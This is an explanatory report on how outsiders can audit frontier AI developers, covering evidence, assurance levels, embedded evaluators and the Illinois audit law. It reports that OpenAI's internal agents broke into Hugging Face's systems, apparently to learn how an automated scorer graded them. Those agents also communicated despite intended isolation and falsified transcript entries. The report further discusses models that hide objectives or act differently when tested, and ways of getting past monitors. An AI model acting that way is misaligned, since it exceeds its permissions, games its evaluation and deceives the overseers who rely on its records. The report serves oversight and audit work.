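| Meters built into chips, cryptographic proof of training | Research | No working system for large training runs |

The methods at the bottom would provide the strongest evidence in a treaty between rivals, but Ansari notes that they are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research advances substantially, a determined state could get around both built-in controls and external sensors.

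A regulator that audits a company within its own borders has an easier task because it can demand purchase records, electricity bills and cloud invoices, and punish a company that falsifies them. To hide a large training run, the company would have to make several sets of records agree, including some that its suppliers hold.

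## What an auditor of an AI developer needs to see

An auditor who knows about every model and data centre still has to check whether the company keeps its promises about them. Twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025, but outsiders find their commitments hard to verify, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*.

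The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim they are checking. The table compares what each kind of evidence can reveal about three typical claims.

| Evidence | "We ran the dangerous-capability tests before release" | "Model weights are protected" | "Internal use is monitored" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Which tests and scores the company reports | Which security measures it describes | Whether it describes any monitoring |
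| Outside testing of the model | Whether the scores are plausible, but not when the company ran the tests | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Internal records | Dates, unreported runs, the release decision | Who can reach the weights, past break-ins | How much use the company logs, what staff did about alerts |
| Staff interviews | Pressure to release, tests that people dropped | Shortcuts around the security rules | Whether anyone reads the alerts |
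| Direct access to systems | Whether the tests give the same results again, on the model customers use | Whether a test team can copy the weights out | Whether the monitoring catches planted misbehaviour |

### Did the company run the tests before release?

A company that says it tested a model before release is claiming that it ran the tests on the version it released, finished them before it decided to release, and reported the results fairly. An outsider who tests the public model may get similar scores, but those scores don't show what the company knew when it made the decision. To find that out, an auditor needs the computer logs of the test runs, the release checklist and the record of the meeting where the decision was made, and should ask the engineers whether anything is missing.

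An auditor can also use the logs to detect selective reporting. Suppose a company must add safeguards if a model scores 48% or more on a hacking test. The model averages 50%, but its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company runs the test four times and publishes only the lowest score, it will report about 45% on average. An auditor who repeats the test once will also get less than 48% about a third of the time, and may wrongly conclude that the company's figure is sound.

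*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three ways to confirm a developer's results. Reviewers can repeat the tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the results to the release decision. Repeating a biology test won't reveal that it measures general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. A reviewer who only reads the test's design won't notice a bug in the scoring code. The Forum adds that repeating a test may require a near-identical version of the model and full details of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.

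The auditor must also check that the model the company tested is the one it now sells. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the tested and sold models. Even when the signatures match, the test results go out of date if the company later relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool, because the same model may then do more harm.

### Could somebody steal the weights?

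A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company may protect its public service well but leave its training computers or stored weights exposed. They report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

An auditor can't detect the copying of a model's weights by checking that they are still there, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium, because the originals stay in place. The auditor needs to see who and what can read the weights, the logs of large transfers, and the reports of past break-ins. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so copying it all at once should stand out in the network logs, but a thief could send it out slowly in small pieces.

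A more direct check is to let a security team try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size. If the team succeeds, the company's claim is false, but a failure shows only that this team found no way out in the time it had. Interviews can help the team decide where to look, since staff often know which security rules their colleagues ignore.

### Does the company monitor its own use?

AI developers use their own models to write code and run experiments. A company may truthfully say that it monitors this use and still fail to respond to most of the models' harmful actions. If it logs 90% of sessions, its software flags 80% of the harmful actions in those sessions, and staff follow up on half of the flags, the company responds to only 36% of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). An auditor can estimate this figure by planting harmless imitations of such actions and measuring the share that staff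 follow up on.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct test in which a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert staff when the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, and that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later.

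### How much access is enough?

With black-box access to a model, auditors can only send inputs and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers all of the internal workings, including the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer).

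Whether an auditor benefits most from deeper access, more queries or more computing power depends on the audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit and varied all three resources. To find out whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. In another audit, the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and access to the model's internals was decisive. For detecting lies by large language models, one layer of activations provided most of the benefit.

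An auditor who can't get deep access may therefore be able to ask for more queries instead, but these are a poor substitute if the developer might falsify the answers. The first two audits used small models the researchers trained themselves, so their results are only a rough guide to auditing a frontier developer.

Documents and model access are also of limited use without people to explain them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

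### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor saw and what the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and cost | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Months; $1 million or more | Several years; several million dollars a year | Continuous; several million dollars a year |
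| Access | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with some safeguards off; a few internal documents | Grey-box access; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across the company | White-box access to all models; the right to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; several audit teams; unannounced inspections |
| What the auditor assumes | The company's statements are largely true | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat |
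| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Carelessness; selective reporting; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
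| Can miss | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Unknown methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

An AAL-1 audit can show whether the model seems dangerous, but the auditor needs AAL-2 to confirm that the company followed its own rule about tests before release. Neither level can rule out a secret model. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

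In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They guessed that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. There has been little visible progress towards either. AAL-3 depends on compute accounting, which is still at the research stage. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still treated the levels as a proposal and described the access required from AAL-2 upwards as the most expansive audit scope in the literature.

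Practical work has begun at lower levels. *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage) describes plans for pilot audits by a new organisation that promotes frontier AI auditing. In December 2026, six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

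### What testing a model's behaviour cannot establish

Regulators increasingly want evidence that a model lacks some dangerous property, such as a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no behavioural test can provide this evidence. One dangerous answer proves that a model can give such answers, but a model that conceals its objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. This problem isn't purely theoretical, because recent models can behave differently when they recognise a test.

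Repeating the same test may not uncover a hidden objective, just as repeated audits of the same type keep missing a well-hidden violation. An auditor can't calculate how much one clean result lowers the chance of a hidden objective, because nobody knows what share of models with hidden objectives the test would catch.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as those about bias or a specific ability. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company commitments, and conclude that independent checkers rarely have the access needed to verify the most serious safety claims. They had to use some judgement to decide what access each rule presumes, and checked only four of the 21 against the original text. A company may comply with a rule just by documenting its procedures, so the lack of access they describe limits what outsiders can verify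 but doesn't mean that companies are breaking the law.

They propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks the model's activations for signs of deception. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one answer in a thousand is deceptive, about ten of every eleven flagged answers would be honest. A second method is to alter part of the model and see whether its behaviour changes, and a third is to compare the model before and after safety training.

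Evidence from inside a model can mislead too. A probe may detect something that accompanies deception rather than deception itself, and a developer might train a model to pass the probe. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would therefore require the three methods to agree, and have regulators ask for more modest claims if a trial of the methods failed.

The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu's main argument is that a regulator may not need proof that a model has no hidden objective if the model couldn't do much harm even with one. A developer can limit what the model has access to, check its actions with separate software, and require a person to approve the risky ones. An auditor can test these controls by having a team, or a model instructed to misbehave, try to get past them. Seth and Sankarapu respond that controls limit the risk only while they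 work, and that laws often concern the model itself. That is true, but auditors can look for weaknesses in the controls now, whereas nobody has a reliable test for the absence of a hidden objective. The test has to be a serious attempt to get past the controls, because a model could find a weakness that the test team missed.

### Models that only the company uses

Many of these controls matter most inside the company, where a model may have permission to change code or start training runs, and where staff sometimes use versions that never refuse a request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined rules adopted or proposed in 2025 and found that it is often unclear whether they cover such models. It also found that assessments can't keep up with constant changes, and that regulators have no independent way to learn which internal models exist.

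Two frontier AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the regulator a confidential summary every quarter. But developers must publish a report on a model only when they make it available to others. They must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines. The regulator doesn't receive the test data behind the quarterly summary and has no way to verify the summary.

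In the European Union, developers must report in detail on a model's abilities only when they put it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. A proposed US federal law would let officials demand code and weights, but they would first need to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on unapproved deployment would apply only to models deployed outside the company.

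An internal model can also change a great deal without triggering a new assessment. A developer might assess it in January, then train it further every day and connect it to new tools through February. If the developer judges each change to be minor, it may have no duty to report anything until the next quarterly summary. A similar problem arises in deciding when a certified AI system has changed substantially, but an internal model has no customers who might notice the change.

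These gaps include models that can do serious damage. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about the models they use for important internal work. The list includes how long the models act without human direction, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, which uses the company forbids, and whether the company has tested its monitoring by trying to fool it. The disclosures should cover models that customers can also use, because the same model may have much greater powers inside the company. Developers could publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or auditors. These disclosures would help an auditor decide where to look, but the auditor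 would still have to check them against logs and interviews.

### Keeping secrets without hiding the findings

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors can take away. The material may include personal data and details that could help people steal or misuse the models. An auditor who works for several developers might also pass ideas from one to another, even by accident.

One solution comes from company takeovers, in which the buyer's "clean team" studies the other firm's secrets in a closed-off "clean room" and stays out of decisions where it could exploit what it has learned. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could similarly work at an AI developer's offices or on monitored laptops, with different auditors seeing different material. They add that the developer should not be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could then prepare its models for the next audit.

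An outside review at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in shows how the terms of a review limit what it can confirm. Three researchers spent six days at the company's offices and worked on seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Redwood Research, which carried out the review with METR, says that OpenAI also gave other feedback, and that the reviewers made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. The review gave an independent account of parts of the incident, but it can't be used to confirm OpenAI's account.

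Companies and outside evaluators disagree about who should control what the evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control, citing trade secrets. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting the company remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable (Krywko).

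This rule would still leave a lot of room for argument. For example, a company could call the number of times it ran a test proprietary, but an auditor may need to publish that number to expose selective reporting. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted version to the public. The public version could also mark every redaction and state whether the conclusion depends on the missing text. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

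### Proving which test ran on which model

An auditor testing a model may not want to give the developer the questions, because the developer could train the model on them, and the developer may not want to give the auditor the model's weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read.

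The auditor and the developer first check a signed message from the hardware confirming that the enclave is running the software they agreed on. Each then sends the enclave its encrypted material. The enclave runs the test and produces an overall score and a signed record containing a hash of the model, the test code and the questions. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The record goes into a public log, and customers can later check that the model answering them has the same hash.

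Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip, and the model ran at about a hundredth of the speed. They expect chips with built-in enclaves could cut the extra cost to about five times the normal cost. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a related system on such chips, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. Seth and Sankarapu consider enclaves practical for models with up to about 70 billion weights, but not yet for the largest models.

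Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51% on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the original. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable. A test of a compressed model could therefore make the original look safer than it is.

With the full model, a signed record would be strong evidence that a particular test gave the stated score, and a dated log entry could show that this happened before release. Neither would show that the test was good, that the model behaves the same way elsewhere, or that the company has no other models. Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have found ways to attack secure enclaves. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in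 any one enclave could then leak the weights.

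## Scheduled, triggered, unannounced and continuous checks inside AI companies

An audit can be badly timed even if the auditor has excellent access. A team that spends March auditing an AI developer learns how the company worked then, but by June the company may have new models, new tools for them and a different monitoring system.

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators review a developer from the inside, with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the think tank GovAI, compares five ways to time such a review. Evaluators can come at the developer's invitation, on a fixed schedule, after certain events or without warning, or they can stay permanently. Charnock and colleagues favour staying permanently, but of the only two pilots they could draw on, one lasted three weeks and the other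 six days.

### Two short pilots

In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring in the first embedded assessment at a frontier AI developer. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the researcher substantial access to internal systems and Anthropic staff answered questions throughout. Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses the researcher found. None of the weaknesses found severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic received a 26-page private report, some METR staff saw a redacted version, and METR published more detailed findings in May.

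The pilot showed that one outsider can quickly find problems that a company doesn't know about. It covered only some of the systems, so it didn't show how well the monitoring works as a whole. Charnock and colleagues add that the published account doesn't mention any check on whether staff acted on the alerts.

The second pilot was the outside review at OpenAI after the company's internal agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the three evaluators studied what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and why. The review did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had conducted its own investigation.

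OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it grew to six days over three trips because the evaluators had doubts about the data. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. For the last trip, OpenAI searched more broadly and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the evaluators already had. The evaluators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

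To test whether agents were missing from the data, the evaluators randomly chose 100 messages that agents had sent each other and checked whether the transcripts included the senders. They concluded that the agents in their data had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, but comparing them was still better than accepting the company's word that the transcripts were complete.

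The review found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer was grading them. The three reviewers could not read that much material themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they expect that some of those agents' mistakes remain. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and METR took no payment.

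### The promises to host evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

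OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access too, according to Charnock and colleagues. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Of the four executives, only Amodei had committed his company to a permanent arrangement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic can't block publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction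 is justified. These terms are much better for readers than OpenAI's, which allowed the company to remove almost any non-public information.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to carry out embedded evaluations. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It concedes that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

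A company can withdraw a voluntary promise. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of the main elements of a law on frontier AI.

### Five ways to time a review

The table adapts Charnock and colleagues' comparison to a company whose systems change every week.

| Timing | What it catches | What it misses | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
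| At the developer's discretion | Problems the company wants help finding | Anything the company would rather not show; changes after the visit | Low, but each visit may need a new agreement |
| Periodic, such as every three months | Lasting weaknesses; earlier findings that nobody fixed | Problems that come and go between visits; anything staff can tidy up beforehand | Regular and easy to plan |
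| Triggered by an event | Effects of a major change or incident | Events that nobody notices or reports; many small changes | Unpredictable, and often high when staff are busiest |
| Unannounced | Shortcuts that staff take when they expect no visit | Problems that take longer than a short visit to find | High for each visit, because staff and equipment must be ready at short notice |
| Continuous | Changes as they happen; repairs that don't last | What staff keep out of sight; what evaluators have come to see as normal | Highest in total, but without repeated set-up |

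The developer decided whether the March pilot would take place. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may invite evaluators when it expects a favourable result, so such a result from a voluntary review is weaker evidence than the same result from one the company could not avoid.

Periodic reviews go out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a four-week period that ended on 16 March. METR published the report on 19 May. In the time between those dates, a company that updates its systems every week would have changed them nine times. If each weekly update has a 2% chance of breaking a safeguard, as in the earlier example of an AI certificate, there is a 23% chance that at least one update breaks a safeguard in the 13 weeks between quarterly reviews.

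A triggered review could follow a big improvement in a model's abilities, new permissions for AI agents, a change to the monitoring system or a serious incident. Most of these events are visible only inside the company, so evaluators depend on the company to report them. The company itself may not know about an incident at first, as when OpenAI took a week to learn of the Hugging Face break-in.

Companies can also dispute whether a change was big enough to trigger a review, as providers of certified AI systems can. One remedy would be to require a review after every tenth update, however minor the updates seem, so that small changes can't add up unchecked.

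Unannounced reviews are expensive mainly because the company has to accommodate outside evaluators. They may need vetting, laptops and escorts, and the company may have to pause a large training run. It could vet evaluators and set up their laptops months ahead, much as medical device makers were told to give auditors visa invitations with the date left blank. Charnock and colleagues think surprise adds little when what is being reviewed is hard to manipulate in advance, which fits the earlier models of inspection timing.

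A review also needs an end point. A fixed length lets both sides plan, but evaluators may run out of time, as they would have at OpenAI if the company had kept to two days. Alternatively, the review can continue until the evaluators have answered an agreed list of questions, up to a maximum length.

### Is it worth staying permanently?

Charnock and colleagues give several reasons for giving evaluators a permanent presence at AI companies. Evaluators can see changes as they happen, investigate an incident without negotiating a new contract, and check that repairs last. They also get to know the company's systems, so they don't have to start again at every visit.

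The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. Suppose a safeguard breaks at a random time and each quarterly review has a 50% chance of finding the fault. The next review is 6.5 weeks away on average, and the fault survives one more quarter on average, so it lasts about 20 weeks. If permanent evaluators instead have a 5% chance of finding it each week, it also lasts about 20 weeks on average, because 13 weekly checks together are about as likely to find it as one quarterly review. Evaluators who spread the same effort over the year therefore don't find this kind of fault any sooner.

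Permanent evaluators do better if they are more likely to find the fault. If they had a 15% chance of finding it each week, the fault would last only about six weeks. They might find it sooner because they know the systems better. At OpenAI, the evaluators learned only on their third trip that a term they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent. Someone who had worked there for months might have known whom to ask on the first day.

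A permanent team could also start investigating an incident sooner. OpenAI and the evaluators agreed the terms of their review on 29 July, 16 days after the period it covered ended. An existing agreement would have removed the time spent negotiating, but not the time OpenAI took to discover what its agents had done.

A company that violates rules deliberately, however, can plan around scheduled checks. If it knows the dates of quarterly reviews, it can skip a safety step for two months and restore it in the third. Permanent evaluators and random visits both leave it no period when skipping the step is safe, but random visits need fewer evaluators. The case for permanent evaluators therefore depends more on knowledge, speed and follow-up than on deterrence.

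Neither pilot tested any of this. METR's work at Anthropic could provide some evidence if METR published how long each weakness had existed before someone found it. Until then, a permanent presence seems easiest to justify for checking monitoring systems and agents' permissions, which change constantly. Charnock and colleagues accept that periodic reviews may be enough where systems change slowly, but expect few such cases.

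### What resident inspectors do elsewhere

Some American regulators already keep inspectors on site. Charnock and colleagues cite three examples:

- In meat plants, nobody may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is present.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant.
- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps a permanent team at banks with assets of more than $500 billion.

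A meat plant can run its line only while an inspector is present. Two inspectors can't watch a whole nuclear plant in the same way, so they choose what to look at. They also see how staff behave on an ordinary day and are already there when something goes wrong. Six evaluators at an AI company would be in a similar position, since they couldn't watch every AI agent or attend every meeting.

Inspectors who spend years in the same building may start to see the company's habits as normal, make friends there or hope for a job. They may also fail to act on what they learn. OCC examiners worked at Wells Fargo while its staff opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. The OCC's 2017 review found that its examiners had known in 2010 about 700 whistleblower complaints but had not properly followed them up.

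Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees.

METR disclosed another pressure in its report on OpenAI. It had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions.

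Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas outsiders can rely on METR's checks only for as long as Anthropic chooses to continue the arrangement. METR's presence is still of some use, because its researcher found real weaknesses in March and Anthropic can't now veto what the team publishes.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them disclose conflicts of interest, and having off-site colleagues review their findings. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Rotation loses some of the knowledge that makes permanent evaluators useful, but it can be gradual. If a team of six replaces two members every six months, each person stays for 18 months, and four members already know the systems whenever two new ones join.

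### Objections from inside the company

Embedded evaluators may overhear plans or see code unrelated to their review. The company can limit this by separating them from other work, recording what they open and checking what they take away. Charnock and colleagues point out that, with strict enough rules, evaluators might pose less risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be free to join a competitor directly.

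The legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultants' report. An AI developer could face the same problem, but it can avoid the risk by refusing assessments as long as they are voluntary. Charnock and colleagues think that developers must largely accept this risk, because the review is meant to reveal problems. An agreement can at least require evaluators to warn the company about a legal demand and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

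They also mention an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings but not hide that a review took place. This might persuade more companies to take part, but most published reports would then be favourable, so readers should treat a review without a published report as a bad sign.

Some employees may avoid the evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Evaluators can compare what people tell them with logs and internal documents. Сизов reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Employees may become more open as they get to know the evaluators, but this familiarity also threatens the evaluators' independence.

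There may not be enough evaluators. If six developers each hosted a team of six, they would need 36 people, a substantial share of the few hundred who worked full-time on independent safety evaluations in early 2026. Many would have to give up other work, such as testing models before release. Standard contracts would save some time, and steady demand should attract more people to the field, but they will take time to train. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests are important as well as access.

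### Combining the methods

A developer that won't host permanent evaluators, or can't find enough of them, could combine three cheaper checks. A permanent team could also use these checks to organise its work.

Auditors would review the company's governance once a year, on an agreed date. They would read board minutes, interview managers and find out who has the power to stop a release. This review can be announced in advance because a company can't create a working chain of command in a week, and the auditors need the right people to be available.

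Auditors would also review each new model before the company starts using it for important internal work, not just before it goes on sale. They would check that staff ran the promised safety tests on the right version and finished them before approving the model. They would repeat this review after a serious incident or a large increase in what agents are allowed to do.

Finally, auditors would examine the company's logs for randomly chosen days. The table shows which violations each check would probably catch.

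| Violation | Yearly governance review | Review of each new model | Random sample of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety team has no real power to delay a release | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Staff skipped a promised test or tested the wrong version | Perhaps, months later | Yes | Perhaps |
| Staff ignore monitoring alerts except when a review is due | No | No | Yes |
| Someone gives agents extra permissions for a few weeks | No | Only if the company reports it | Yes, if the sample includes those weeks |
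| The company uses a secret model on computers that keep no logs | Only if somebody talks | No | No |

Suppose the auditors examine 30 random days a year. If staff ignore alerts on one day in ten, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one such day. If they ignore them only during one hectic week, the chance falls to about 45%. Hectic weeks often come just before a new model is ready, so the review of that model should include the logs from the preceding weeks.

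Auditors can get the benefit of surprise without visiting unannounced. The company's logging system could send them a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the latest entries every hour. Months later, a public random draw would select the days to examine, and the company would have to produce logs that match the hashes. The locked mailboxes at nuclear fuel factories work on the same principle.

The company would know when the auditors were coming, so it could arrange escorts and avoid interrupting a training run. But it couldn't tailor the records to the audit, because it would have had to finalize them before anyone knew which days the auditors would check. The auditors would also read only 8% of the year's logs, which would limit costs, since six days of analysis can use $400,000 worth of computing.

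A hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the system sent it, but not that the record was true or complete. The company or an AI agent could falsify an entry within the hour. In the OpenAI review, more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although the cases METR found were small experiments. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity.

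Like the evaluators at OpenAI, auditors can look for gaps by taking a random sample from one record and searching for the same events in another. For example, they could pick 100 jobs from the data centre's billing records and check that each appears in the monitoring logs. If 3% of jobs were missing from the logs, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The comparison works best if the developer doesn't control both records, so a cloud provider's bills would be better evidence than the developer's own.

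## What laws and company commitments require of AI developers

No law requires the combination of checks just described. Illinois is the only US state that will require frontier AI developers to undergo independent audits, and the first are due in 2028. Other laws require developers to publish documents, report incidents or answer a regulator's questions. The remaining measures are bills that have not become law and company commitments. They can all be compared by who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see, when the check happens, who learns the result and what the penalties are for violations.

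### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 2028, each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

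Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. These restrictions prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who reports a violation can still lose next year's contract. Auditors in Gujarat reported many violations as compliance even though the state had term limits and certification, and Illinois has neither. The Act's penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who signs a false report faces little risk of punishment under it.

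The Act doesn't define "financial interest" either. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation, and it isn't clear whether a partnership of that size would stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic under Illinois law.

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. Test logs and minutes of release decisions should count as materials. It is less clear that the auditor can interview staff, query an internal model or try to get past the company's monitoring. The Act has no procedure for settling disputes about what is necessary. The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. With generous access, an auditor could reach something like AAL-2, the level at which auditors reproduce tests and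 sample internal logs, but a developer that reads the clause narrowly could keep the audit close to a review of documents.

The audit covers the section of the Act that deals with frameworks, reports on new models and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different section, so the auditor may look at the developer's procedure for handling incidents without checking whether the developer reported them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

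The Act requires an audit every year but doesn't set its date, its length, or a deadline for finishing it. The developer and the auditor will presumably agree on the date and length, so the developer will know when the auditor is coming.

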